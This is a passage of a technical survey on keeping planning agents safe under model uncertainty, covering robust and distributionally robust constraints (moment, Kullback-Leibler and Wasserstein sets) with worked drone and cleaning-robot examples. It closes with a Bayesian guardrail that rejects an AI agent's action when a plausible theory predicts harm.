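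The 3.24 percent figure would also be correct if the solvent's strength could change between steps. Grand-Clément shows that, for a policy that depends only on the current state, the rectangular worst case equals the worst case against an adversary who chooses the model again at every step after seeing the state. For example, the solvent might be weak when the robot applies it and strong by the rinse because some of the water has evaporated. A rectangular set is therefore easier to justify for something that drifts, such as wear on a motor, than for something fixed, such as the drone's mass.

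A designer can avoid the overstatement by defining the set through the unknown quantity itself, here q. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes such indirectly defined sets as narrower and less conservative. The planner can try many values of a single unknown, but the general hardness result may apply when there are dozens of unknowns that each affect many states.

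Rectangular sets can also hide the benefit of learning. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent keeps returning to a junction with two actions. In one model, the left action always earns a reward of 1 and the right action earns nothing, and in the other model the rewards are swapped. An agent without memory can do no better than toss a coin at every visit. An agent with memory can toss a coin on the first visit, see whether it was rewarded and choose correctly from then on. If each step's reward is weighted at 90 percent of the previous step's, the guaranteed returns are 2.37 without memory and 4.29 with it.

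If the set also includes every mixture of the two models, as an interval model would, then in one mixture both actions lead to the reward half the time. Memory doesn't help there, so the guarantee falls back to 2.37. Grand-Clément proves that for closed, convex, s-rectangular sets, some policy without memory is always optimal. An agent's ability to learn as it acts therefore can't improve the robust guarantee over such a set.

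### Building an interval model from data

Badings and colleagues developed a way to compute the intervals for a linear system, such as a simple model of the drone, with an unknown parameter (the mass) and random noise (the wind). They assume a range for the mass but no particular distribution for the wind.

They divide the possible positions and speeds into a grid of regions and treat each region as a state. Each action aims the drone at a target region. They draw many samples of the noise and, for each one, compute a box that contains every point the drone could reach, whatever its mass within the range. The drone is certain to land in a region that contains the whole box, and might land in one that the box only partly overlaps. The share of boxes that lie entirely inside a region gives a low estimate of the transition probability, and the share that touch it gives a high one.

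Because the number of samples is limited, Badings and colleagues widen both estimates. For the upper limit, they use Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) for N samples, where β is the largest allowed probability that the limit is wrong. They compute the lower limit with a different bound and the same β, so each interval is wrong with probability at most 2β. In a model with L regions and K actions, the probability that any interval is wrong is at most 2βLK. This bound is the confidence shortfall δ.

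If there are 480 regions and 480 actions, and β is one in ten million, then δ is about 4.6 percent. With 20,000 samples, the Hoeffding margin is 2 percentage points, so even a transition that never occurs in the samples gets an upper limit of 2 percent on its probability. Raising the confidence by making β a hundred times smaller increases the margin only to 2.3 points, but halving the margin takes four times as many samples.

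The planner applies the worst-case recursion to this model and finds the controller with the highest guaranteed probability of reaching the goal safely. With confidence 1 − δ, the real system succeeds with at least that probability for every mass in the range.

In a 2022 test by Badings and colleagues, the drone had to reach a target position within 12 steps without going too fast. They set the noise close to zero to isolate the effect of the mass. They called a controller unsafe if its simulated success rate fell below the guarantee. Their controllers were safe from every starting state, even at masses well outside the range. Controllers planned for a mass of exactly 1 kg were unsafe from 6 percent of starting states when the true mass was at the edge of the range. But the stated confidence covers only the noise samples. The range for the mass was an assumption that the samples could not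 have corrected.

Sampling error alone can also make a guarantee false. In *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions*, Badings, Jansen and colleagues (2023) compare interval models with models that treat observed frequencies as exact probabilities, using the task of flying a drone past obstacles in turbulence. In 10,000 simulated flights per controller, the controllers that used observed frequencies as exact probabilities succeeded much less often than their models predicted, while the interval guarantees held. One likely reason is that a planner that maximizes its estimated success rate tends to favor actions whose estimates are too high.

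The main practical limit is the number of regions, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* includes a heating problem with five rooms and five radiators, which is too large for a single grid. Even two rooms modeled together on the coarsest grid exhausted the computer's memory. Badings and colleagues therefore handled each room separately and treated heat from its neighbors as an unknown disturbance within fixed bounds. On the finest grid, allowing for uncertain radiator power raised the number of transitions from 52 million to 82 million and the running time from 5 to 8 minutes.

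### Sets around a learned model

Planners can avoid a grid by defining the set as all models close to a learned one. Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, allow any transition probabilities within a total variation distance ρ of the learned ones, separately for each state and action. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the risk of harm at the next step is p under the learned model, the worst-case risk is therefore p + ρ, capped at 1.

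The algorithm plans only for the current state, by sampling possible futures from the learned model and shifting probability toward the bad ones. Its computation doesn't depend on the number of states, and with enough samples the result comes as close as desired to the best worst-case value. In tests on two problems with inaccurate models, it had far fewer catastrophic failures than the same kind of planner without the robust step. The guarantee requires the true model to be within ρ of the learned one.

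Methods for neural networks often give up the formal guarantee. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) make a trained agent more cautious when it chooses an action. As the agent looks ahead with its learned model, the algorithm shifts each predicted state slightly in the direction that lowers its estimated value. The agent stops looking ahead where several learned models disagree, because without this check the method made it perform worse in one test.

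In simulations of a hopping robot with an altered body mass, robustness improved as the allowed distance grew, was stable between 0.045 and 0.075, and declined at 0.12, so a larger set is not always safer in practice. Herremans and colleagues acknowledge that their adversary attacks the values learned in normal training, which may differ from the true worst-case values.

### When reward and safety have different worst cases

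A designer may want a guaranteed reward as well as guaranteed safety. In a robust constrained Markov decision process, the goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those that meet every constraint in the worst case. The worst-case models for reward and for safety come from the same set but can differ.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in its home state but must meet a quota of time in the other state. Each step counts half as much as the one before. At home, the agent can stay or try to leave, and an attempt to leave fails with probability p. The agent knows only that p is between 0.25 and 0.75. After a successful attempt, it returns home at the next step.

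The quota is hardest to meet when p is 0.75, because most attempts to leave fail and the agent has to try often. The reward is lowest when p is 0.25, because most of those attempts succeed. With a quota of 0.1, the best policy without memory tries to leave 42 percent of the time and guarantees a reward of 1.727. An agent that knew p could earn 1.9 whichever value it had. The guaranteed reward is lower because the policy has to prepare for both models, though only one can be true.

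The conflict also undermines a standard method for constrained problems, which penalizes breaking the constraint, finds the best policy under that penalty, and adjusts the penalty until the constraint holds. The method relies on strong duality, which means that with the right penalty, the penalized problem has the same optimal value as the original constrained problem. Strong duality holds for ordinary constrained Markov decision processes under mild conditions, but Ma and colleagues prove that it can fail for robust ones. Their numerical illustration uses a quota of 1, which no policy can meet because the highest worst-case value in the example is 2/9. With a quota of 0.1, their formulas give 1.727 for the constrained problem and 1.755 for the penalized one, which is a small gap.

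The gap depends on which policies are allowed. Suppose the agent randomly decides at the start either to try to leave at every opportunity, with probability 45 percent, or never to try. This policy meets the quota of 0.1 and guarantees 1.755, which closes the gap. But it meets the quota only on average, since in 55 percent of runs the agent never leaves home. That would be inadequate if the constraint were meant to prevent harm. Ma and colleagues also point out that a gap doesn't prove that price-based algorithms will fail.

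Rectified Robust Policy Optimization uses no Lagrange multipliers. In each round, it estimates the current policy's worst-case reward and its worst-case value for each constraint. If the policy violates a constraint by more than a set tolerance, the next update improves that constraint. If all constraints hold within the tolerance but the reward is below the best so far, the update improves the reward. Otherwise, the algorithm stores the policy and raises the reward target. At the end, it returns the best stored policy.

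After T rounds, the returned policy's reward falls short of the best by an amount of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the largest total variation distance between any two models in the set. The same expression bounds how far the policy may violate the constraints. When the models differ widely, running more rounds therefore can't guarantee that the violation shrinks to zero. Ma and colleagues left c out of an earlier version and corrected the error after a public review discussion. They compare their method with one by Kitamura and colleagues that has no c term but is slower. Kitamura and colleagues' method needs about 16 times as many rounds to halve its error, while Ma and colleagues' method needs four times as many to halve its 1/√T term.

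Their experiments limit expected total cost rather than the probability of harm. In a small grid with hazards, the robust algorithm learned a longer, safer route, while its non-robust predecessor learned the shortest one, which risks breaking the limit when the ground is slippery. In a task where a car must climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, the robust version had much lower costs when gravity was 20 percent stronger than normal. Ma and colleagues compared three robust methods on a simulated running robot with an energy limit. The method that ignored the limit scored highest but broke it. Their own method scored higher than the price-based one, which also took the limit into account.

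## Requiring safety under every distribution of a set: distributionally robust chance constraints

A Bayesian constraint relies on a single distribution over models, and a robust constraint gives the models no probabilities at all. A distributionally robust constraint falls between the two. The designer chooses a set of probability distributions for the unknown quantities, called the ambiguity set. Writing D for this set, a policy π is feasible if

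max over Q in D of Q(harm | π) ≤ ε.

Here Q(harm | π) is the probability of harm when the unknown quantities follow the distribution Q. Those quantities may be the gusts a drone will meet, the costs of its actions, or the model itself.

### Doubting the probabilities without discarding them

The cleaning robot gave the harmful model of the new solvent a probability of 1 percent. Suppose its designer doubts that figure but sees no reason to go above 3 percent. The worst distribution in the set then gives the harmful model 3 percent, so the solvent's worst-case risk on one floor is 3 percent. If the set contained only the original distribution, the constraint would be the predictive one and the risk would be 1 percent. If it contained every way of dividing the probability between the two models, the constraint would be the robust one and the risk would be 100 percent.

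The designer can therefore choose how far to trust the prior. An unlikely model still gets more than its estimated weight, but it doesn't determine on its own whether a policy satisfies the constraint, as it can under a robust constraint.

Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, give two reasons for using a set of distributions. First, even after many observations, a planner may not know the true distribution exactly, and a decision that is best for the wrong distribution can turn out badly. Second, some events happen once or never, so they have no true distribution. In that case, the set is only the collection of beliefs the planner wants protection against, and the planner can't defend it by saying that it probably contains the truth.

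Researchers have mostly defined these sets either by moments, such as the mean and variance, or by a maximum distance from a nominal distribution. The choice matters a lot when the permitted risk is small.

### Known mean and variance

Suppose harm occurs when some quantity, such as the load on a beam, exceeds a threshold. The planner knows the mean and standard deviation of the quantity but not the shape of its distribution. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the probability that it exceeds its mean by k standard deviations or more is at most 1/(1 + k²), and one distribution reaches that bound. Setting the bound equal to ε gives the required margin between the mean and the threshold:

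k = √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations.

At ε = 0.01 the margin is 9.95 standard deviations, whereas 2.33 would be enough for a distribution known to be normal. At ε = 0.001 the margin is 31.6 standard deviations, compared with 3.09 for the normal. Cutting the permitted risk to a tenth roughly triples the margin when the shape is unknown, but increases it by only about a third when the shape is known to be normal.

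The distribution that gives the 9.95 takes only two values. In 99 percent of cases the quantity is a tenth of a standard deviation below its mean, and in the other 1 percent it is 9.95 standard deviations above. Few real loads behave like this, but we can't rule it out from the mean and variance alone. The structure that Li and colleagues analyzed had a failure probability of 0.27 percent under normal distributions. With the same means and variances but no assumption about shape, its worst-case failure probability was 11.4 percent.

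The planner may not know the moments exactly either. Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022) extend the formula to that case in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*. If the true variance may be up to δ₀ times the estimate, they multiply the margin by √δ₀, so a possible doubling of the variance raises the margin from 9.95 to 14.1. If the mean may also be wrong, they add a term for the largest possible error in the mean.

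Gao and Kleywegt call it a "curious assumption" that a planner knows certain moments exactly and nothing else. In practice, planners either have data, which reveal more than two moments, or have no data and don't know even those two. They also cite a stock-ordering problem in which guarding against the two-point distribution led to a decision that did poorly in more likely situations.

More data doesn't solve this problem, because a moment set doesn't shrink to a single distribution as observations accumulate, as Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018) point out in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*. Even after a million observations that look normally distributed, the planner has to keep a margin of 9.95 standard deviations. Researchers have narrowed the set by assuming, for example, that the distribution is symmetric or has a single peak, but those assumptions then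 need justification.

### Kullback-Leibler balls

A set can also contain all distributions close to a nominal one, such as the frequencies in the data. One common measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a distribution Q and a nominal distribution P it is

Σₓ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. The divergence is zero if Q and P are equal and grows when Q gives a lot of probability to outcomes that are rare under P. A Kullback-Leibler ball of radius r contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most r.

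With this set, the worst case takes a simple form. An adversary who wants to raise the probability of harm at the least cost in divergence multiplies the probabilities of all harmful outcomes by one factor and those of all harmless outcomes by another. The cost then depends only on the probability of harm before and after the change. A distributionally robust constraint at level ε is therefore the same as an ordinary chance constraint under the nominal distribution at a stricter level ε′, which solves

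ε ln(ε/ε′) + (1 − ε) ln((1 − ε)/(1 − ε′)) = r.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, credits Hu and Hong (2013) with this equivalence. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), an earlier review, credits Jiang and Guan with explicit formulas for the stricter level. Planners like the result because they can keep their existing software and change only this level.

That number can become very small. At ε = 0.01 and a radius of 0.05, the nominal risk must be below about 2.5 in 100,000, or 400 times stricter than the original limit. A radius of 0.01 gives about 1.6 in 1,000, and a radius of 0.1 gives 1.7 in 10 million. When the radius is several times ε, a good approximation is

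ε′ ≈ (ε/2.718) × exp(−r/ε).

The exponent contains the ratio of the radius to the permitted risk, so even a radius that looks small can have a very large effect when the harm is rare. In the earlier calculation with a uniform prior, an agent needed 98 safe trials to reduce its predictive risk to 1 percent. It would need about 40,000 to reach 0.0025 percent, though with that much data a designer would normally choose a smaller radius.

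Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, compared several distances on the same 25 normal distributions, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each distance, they found the nominal normal distribution and the smallest ball around it that covered all 25. The stricter level corresponding to ε = 0.01 was 0.0003 for the χ² distance and zero for the Hellinger distance, the total variation distance and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the formula above gives about 2 in 100 billion, which rounds to zero.

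The exception was a set that limits the likelihood ratio. It contains every distribution that gives no event more than M times its nominal probability, so the stricter level is ε/M. The smallest M that covered the 25 distributions was 2.05, which gives a level of 0.0049, and this advantage persists however small ε becomes. But the nominal distribution needs tails at least as heavy as those of every distribution it covers. In this example, its standard deviation was 2.03, slightly above the largest standard deviation among the 25.

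Applying the likelihood-ratio set to the posterior over models gives the conditional value-at-risk. With M = 20, the adversary can raise the weight of the new solvent's harmful model from 1 percent to 20 percent. The resulting risk equals the average risk over the worst 5 percent of the posterior.

### When the nominal distribution rules harm out

A Kullback-Leibler ball can also be far too lenient. If the nominal distribution gives an outcome zero probability, every distribution in the ball does too, because the divergence would otherwise be infinite. In the robot's nominal model the new solvent is harmless, so the solvent satisfies the constraint for a ball of any radius around that model. By contrast, in a ball of radius 0.05 around the 1 percent and 99 percent weights, the harmful model's weight can rise to 5.5 percent.

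The likelihood-ratio set has the same defect because M times zero is zero. Chen and colleagues consider the problem serious when data are few or the unknown quantity has many dimensions, because the sample is then unlikely to contain every possible outcome. They mention one remedy, from Jiang and Guan, that replaces the raw frequencies with a smoothed estimate that gives some probability to outcomes near the observed ones.

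Reversing the roles of Q and P in the divergence gives a measure known as Burg entropy, which has the opposite fault. It lets the adversary move some probability to any event, and Gao and Kleywegt explain that the amount depends only on the radius, not on how extreme the event is. At a radius of 0.05, an event that has never occurred can receive up to 4.9 percent of the probability, whether it is a scratched floor or a collapsed building.

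### Wasserstein balls

These divergences compare the probabilities of each outcome separately and ignore how similar different outcomes are. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate the consequence with photographs. The planner sees a low-contrast version of the true image, taken by a poor camera, and needs a ball around the observed histogram of gray levels that is large enough to include the true histogram. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the low-contrast image is 5.05 for the true image but only 2.33 for one so dark that few details are visible. Any ball that includes the true histogram therefore also includes the dark image's histogram.

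The Wasserstein distance puts the two images in the expected order, with distances of 30.7 and 84.0. It measures the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability, where effort is the amount moved times the distance it travels. For the same amount of probability, a large jump therefore adds more to the Wasserstein distance than a small distortion of the data. A Wasserstein ball can also include distributions that give probability to outcomes nobody has observed, but the farther those outcomes lie from the observed ones, the less probability they can receive.

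Chen and colleagues present a theorem, which they credit to Blanchet and Murthy and to Gao and Kleywegt, that describes the worst distribution in such a ball around observed data. Suppose there are N observed outcomes, each with probability 1/N, and the ball has radius θ. The adversary can then move outcomes by a total distance of θN. To make an unsafe outcome as probable as possible, it moves the outcome nearest to the unsafe set across the boundary, then the next nearest, and so on until it has used up that distance. It usually moves only part of the last outcome's probability.

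Chen and colleagues derive an exact test from this. The constraint holds if and only if moving a share ε of the data into the unsafe set would use at least the whole budget:

(1/N) × (sum of the εN smallest distances to the unsafe set) ≥ θ.

With 1,000 outcomes, ε = 0.01 and a radius of 0.05, the ten outcomes nearest the unsafe set must lie at least 5 units from it on average. In general, for a radius θ, the average distance of the nearest fraction ε of outcomes must be at least θ/ε. Xie (2018) independently found an equivalent condition, written in terms of conditional value-at-risk, in *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance*.

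Suppose a drone has passed an obstacle 1,000 times, with clearances of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000 centimeters. The radius is 0.05 centimeters, so the adversary can move the 1,000 flights by a total of 50 centimeters. Moving the nine closest flights into the obstacle takes 45. The remaining 5 centimeters are enough to move half of the tenth flight's probability. The worst-case probability of a collision is therefore 9.5 in 1,000, and the drone passes at ε = 0.01. If every clearance were half as large, the same 50 centimeters would be enough to move about 13.6 flights, and the drone would fail.

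The adversary applies the entire shift, which averages half a millimeter per flight, to the 1 percent of flights that came closest to the obstacle, so each of those moves 5 centimeters. With a Kullback-Leibler ball around the observed frequencies, the estimated risk would have been zero, because the drone never hit the obstacle in the data.

Planning with a Wasserstein ball is hard in theory, mostly because ordinary chance constraints on sampled data are already NP-hard. For a linear safety condition, Chen and colleagues turn the problem into a mixed-integer program with one binary variable for each of the N data points. The version without a ball has the same number of binary variables, and adding the ball introduces only N + 1 continuous variables and N constraints.

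A properly calibrated ball contains the true distribution with a chosen confidence and shrinks as data accumulate. In practice, planners often choose the radius in other ways. Xie recommends cross-validation, which tests several radii on held-out data. This can reduce excess caution, but the chosen radius no longer has a stated confidence shortfall δ.

The method also needs a meaningful measure of how far each outcome is from harm. If the robot records only "sound" or "damaged" and counts those outcomes as one unit apart, the worst-case risk is the observed frequency of damage plus the radius. Total variation distance gives the same result. In both cases, near misses count the same as comfortable successes.

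### Margins compared

We can compare the sets by taking a standard normal distribution as the nominal one and asking how many standard deviations its mean must be from the threshold.

| Permitted risk ε | Normal distribution, known exactly | Kullback-Leibler ball, radius 0.05 | Wasserstein ball, radius 0.05 standard deviations | Only mean and variance known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.64 | 2.40 | 3.06 | 4.36 |
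| 0.01 | 2.33 | 4.06 | 7.67 | 9.95 |
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 10.5 | 53.4 | 31.6 |

The two radii have different units, so equal values don't represent the same amount of uncertainty, and the margins are best compared down each column. The Wasserstein margin grows almost in proportion to 1/ε, because the adversary can concentrate a fixed budget on a smaller share of cases as ε falls. At ε = 0.001 it exceeds even the margin for an unknown shape, because the moment set limits the variance and the Wasserstein ball doesn't. A designer who lowers the permitted risk without revisiting the radius can end up with a far more cautious constraint than intended.

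### Unknown rewards, known dynamics

All the calculations so far concern a single decision. Nguyen and colleagues apply ambiguity sets to Markov decision processes, but they assume that the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain. The agent looks for the policy with the highest y such that the expected return is at least y with probability 1 − ε under every reward distribution in the set.

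This is manageable when the transitions are known, because a policy then determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so its mean and variance follow from those of the rewards. With a moment set, the guaranteed return is the mean minus √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations, and finding the best policy is a convex problem that standard software can solve. With a Wasserstein ball around observed rewards, finding the best policy becomes a mixed-integer problem.

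Xia, Liu and Lisser (2023), in *Distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process with Kullback-Leibler divergence*, keep the known transitions and use Kullback-Leibler balls, with the stricter risk level described above. They also constrain further rewards, which could represent safety requirements, either individually or jointly. The problem is convex with individual constraints but not with a joint one, so they solve the joint version with an approximate search.

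In these "chance-constrained" methods, the return is already averaged over runs, so the probability is only over the unknown rewards. The methods therefore don't limit the probability of harm in a single run, and their ε plays the role of δ in the percentile constraint. They suit an agent that knows where its actions lead but not what rewards will follow. They don't cover unknown dynamics, such as a drone's unknown mass, which affects where the drone goes.

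### A model redrawn at every step

When the transitions are uncertain, the ambiguity set contains distributions over models. An adversary picks a distribution from the set, and a model is then drawn at random from that distribution. The result depends on whether the model is drawn once for the whole run or again at every step.

Grand-Clément proves that the second version reduces to a robust Markov decision process. If the agent uses each drawn model for only one step, only the average transition probabilities matter. For example, a 2 percent chance of drawing a model in which damage is certain has the same effect on that step as a single model in which damage has a 2 percent probability. The adversary is therefore in effect choosing from the set of these averages.

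The theorem assumes that the adversary can choose the distribution for each state separately, which makes the set of averages rectangular. If that set is also closed and convex, the algorithms for robust constraints can find an optimal policy. The guaranteed return is the same even if the adversary can change the distribution at every step.

The reduction discards information about how much the models disagree. Grand-Clément analyzes a Wasserstein ball around a sample of models, in which the adversary may shift each model as long as the average shift stays within the radius. For example, a sample of 100 models that each assign a solvent a 1 percent risk of damage has the same average risk as a sample in which one model assigns 100 percent and the other 99 assign zero. If the radius is 2 percentage points of damage probability and distance is measured as the ordinary average, the worst case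 at each step is 3 percent for both samples.

Queeney and Benosman use a related construction in safe reinforcement learning. Their agent has a distribution over transition models and applies a risk measure to it at every transition. They prove that this is equivalent to a distributionally robust problem in which an adversary reweights the models. Because the risk measure already accounts for the worst distribution, training doesn't have to search for it and needs data from only one environment. In their tests on simulated control tasks, the learned policies stayed safe across a range of altered environments.

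Their constraint limits expected total cost rather than the probability of harm, and it applies the risk measure anew at each step. If the risk measure is the average over the worst 5 percent of models, every use of the new solvent counts as a 20 percent risk of harm, so a run of 100 floors counts as 20 expected harms, compared with one under the original weights.

### A model drawn once and kept

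A solvent's chemistry doesn't change between floors, so the robot's model is drawn only once. Grand-Clément treats the single-draw case as a separate problem and notes that it is generally intractable, even when the ambiguity set holds a single distribution over two models. As with the Bayesian average, checking a given policy is easier than finding the best one. The planner can sample models, compute the policy's probability of harm in each, and then shift as much weight as the set allows toward the models where harm is most likely.

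The redrawn version can be too strict or too lenient, so it is not a reliably cautious substitute. Suppose the ambiguity set allows the harmful model any weight up to 2 percent.

| Harm event | Worst case, model drawn once | Worst case, model redrawn for each floor |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 100 floors damaged | 2% | about 87% |
| First two floors both damaged | 2% | 0.04% |
| More than 50 of 100 floors damaged | 2% | practically 0 |

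Redrawing greatly overstates the chance of at least one damaged floor, because the solvent can turn out harmful on any of a hundred separate draws. It understates the risk of harms that require several failures together. The second row is like a system with a backup, where harm occurs only if both parts fail. If one unknown flaw would disable both, the redrawn calculation puts the risk at a fiftieth of its true worst case, so a policy with a worst-case risk of 2 percent could pass at ε = 0.001.

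When the model is redrawn at each step, the agent also cannot learn from experience, because finding one floor sound gives it no information about the next. The redrawn version suits conditions that do vary from step to step, such as gusts of wind whose distribution the agent has only estimated. A designer who uses it for an unknown fact about the world should first check whether the harm event depends on repeated failures.

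### Tests in learning and control

Two 2026 studies apply Wasserstein balls to controllers. Both replace the chance constraint with a limit on conditional value-at-risk, which is stricter but easier to optimize.

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, train a policy to imitate an expert that steers a simulated drone. The method draws a Wasserstein ball around the drone's predicted next position and adds a penalty during training whenever the worst distribution in the ball violates a safety limit. For n linear limits, each limit must hold with a margin of

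radius/√(ε/n).

With two limits and ε = 0.01, that is about 14 times the radius. The result resembles the moment formula because the distance used here is a root mean square, so a ball around a single point contains every distribution whose root-mean-square distance from that point is within the radius. With one limit, the factor would be 10, close to the moment set's 9.95.

The expert flew in a circle of radius 0.8, and the safe region ended at 0.8 in two directions, so the ideal path touched the boundary. The policy learned from ten expert flights of 150 data points each. The simulated disturbances combined random noise with oscillating forces of random strength and frequency.

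A standard imitation policy followed the circle in calm conditions and strayed from it under disturbances. Adding an adaptive controller, which estimates and counteracts disturbances during flight, brought the drone closer to the circle. The drone entered the unsafe region in all three cases. With the same adaptive controller, the policy trained with the safety penalty kept the drone away from the boundary and followed the expert closely elsewhere.

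Aboudonia and Hovakimyan show the flight paths but give no violation rates. They also chose the radius empirically, so they state no confidence level for the result. Only the last policy had any information about the safety limits during training. Comparing it with a policy trained with the same limits and a fixed margin would have separated the benefit of the ball from the benefit of knowing the limits.

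Chen and Doerschel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies*, study model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. They test it on a simulated gasoline engine that ignites its fuel by compression instead of a spark. Small irregularities in one combustion cycle carry over to the next, which makes the engine hard to control. The controller has to keep the midpoint of combustion between 4 and 11 degrees of crankshaft rotation after the piston's highest point, with a target of 7 degrees.

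They compare two controllers that use the same Wasserstein ball, with a radius of 0.008 around 15 recent disturbance sequences. The established "tube-based" controller corrects errors with a fixed rule, while the new one also optimizes how it will respond to disturbances. Chen and Doerschel prove that, under mild conditions, the new controller can start safely from at least as large a set of states. Both had a permitted violation probability of 10 percent and planned four cycles ahead. The results come from 60 simulated runs:

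| | New controller | Tube-based controller |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint above 11 degrees | 1.52% | 2.07% |
| Midpoint below 4 degrees | 0.99% | 0.77% |
| Variance of the midpoint | 2.26 | 2.43 |

The new controller had fewer violations in total, 2.5 percent against 2.8 percent, and followed changes in the required engine output more closely. These percentages can't be compared directly with the permitted 10 percent, because that limit applies to a whole plan of four cycles and the results count individual cycles. If each violation fell in a different plan, a rate of 2.5 percent per cycle would mean violations in about 10 percent of plans.

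The small sample also limits what the ball can represent. At a permitted risk of 10 percent, the worst share of the 15 sequences is one and a half sequences. At ε = 0.001, that share would contain one sequence only if the sample had 1,000. Both controllers use a ball, so the experiment measures the value of the more flexible response, not how much safety the ball adds over treating the 15 sequences as the true distribution.

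## Rejecting an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a committee of well-informed people whose different theories of the world fit the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee judges whether an action is safe by averaging its members' risk estimates, it can badly underestimate the risk when the member with the correct theory is in the minority. Suppose nine of ten members put the risk at 0.1 percent and the other puts it at 60 percent. The average is about 6 percent, which is only a tenth of the true risk if the other member is right. The committee can avoid this mistake by using the highest estimate, because that can't be lower than the correct one.

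In practice, theories differ in how well they fit the data, so Bengio and colleagues use the posterior to select the plausible ones, then take the worst case among them. Their method therefore needs a prior, as a Bayesian constraint does, but an unlikely theory in the selected set counts as much as a likely one, as in a robust constraint.

The method is meant as a guardrail, a check that runs whenever an agent proposes an action and rejects it if the risk may be too high. Nobody can test an AI system in every possible situation in advance, but assessing one action in one situation may be manageable. A "theory" here is a model in the earlier sense, except that its predictions may depend on the whole history so far. It can also include an interpretation of an ambiguous safety rule, so the same posterior covers uncertainty about what counts as harm.

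Take five theories that began with equal prior weights of 20 percent. The data have changed those weights, and the theories disagree about a proposed action:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Weight as a share of all theories ranked at or above it | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 100% | 0 |
| Second | 30% | 33% | 0.1% |
| Third | 9% | 9.1% | 1% |
| Fourth | 0.9% | 0.9% | 40% |
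| Fifth | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% |

The posterior average of the risk is 0.58 percent, and the worst case over all five theories is 100 percent.

### Independent observations

Suppose the observations are drawn independently from the fixed distribution that the true theory describes. Bengio and colleagues assume that there are countably many theories, that no two are identical, and that the true one has nonzero prior probability. A theorem Joseph Doob proved in 1949 then implies that the posterior converges to the true theory. After some number of observations, the true theory has the highest posterior probability and keeps it.

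When the true theory has the largest posterior weight, the guardrail can find an upper limit on the risk of harm. It multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm that theory predicts, then picks the theory with the largest product. The chosen theory's predicted probability of harm is at least as large as the true probability, because its product is at least as large as the true theory's and its weight is no larger.

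In the table, the fourth theory has the largest product, so the rule gives a risk of 40 percent. If the fifth theory were true, that figure would be far too low. The guarantee wouldn't apply yet, because the true theory would rank last.

The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, and an agent can't tell from the ranking alone whether the top theory is the true one. The number can be large when theories make similar predictions. Bengio and colleagues note that with each observation, the logarithm of the odds in favor of the true theory over a rival grows on average by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. If a solvent damages 2 percent of floors and the rival theory predicts 1 percent, the divergence is about 0.0039 per floor, so it takes about 765 floors to shift the odds by a factor of 20.

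It is also unrealistic to assume that an agent's observations are independent, because its actions affect what it observes next. Bengio and colleagues say that for safety-critical decisions they would rather be too cautious and assume less.

### The cautious set

When observations depend on the past, the true theory may never reach the top of the ranking. The guardrail therefore considers a set of theories. It ranks them by posterior weight and keeps a theory if

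its weight ≥ α × (total weight of all theories ranked at or above it, including itself).

The guardrail compares the share in the third column of the table with the plausibility cutoff α, a number between 0 and 1. A cutoff of 0.05 keeps the first three theories, and 0.005 keeps the first four.

The set comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, who used it for an agent that learns to imitate a person. Bengio and colleagues apply it to the probability of harm. Write w for the prior weight of the true theory. If

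α < δ × w,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the largest one predicted within the cautious set. A single δ covers every step and every action the agent might consider, however long it runs. The result requires w to be above zero, so the true theory must be among those the agent considers.

For the five theories, w is 0.2 whichever one is true. The choice of δ then decides what the guardrail can guarantee:

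| Tolerated probability that the guarantee fails (δ) | α must be below | Theories kept at a cutoff just below that | Upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01 | First three | 1% |
| 1% | 0.002 | First four | 40% |
| 0.1% | 0.0002 | All five | 100% |

At δ = 5 percent, the limit is only slightly above the posterior average. A designer who wants more confidence has to keep the fourth theory, which raises the limit to 40 percent. Like a robust constraint, the method can be very sensitive to which theories the set includes, but here the prior and δ determine the set.

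Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't need the cautious set. This bound is the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, as in the independent case, divided by δ × w. For the five theories at δ = 5 percent, that gives 0.0036/0.01, or 36 percent, compared with 1 percent from the cautious set. With many theories, δ × w becomes so small that the weaker bound often exceeds 100 percent and is uninformative. However, the stronger bound requires approximating the cautious set, which is computationally much harder than approximating the posterior.

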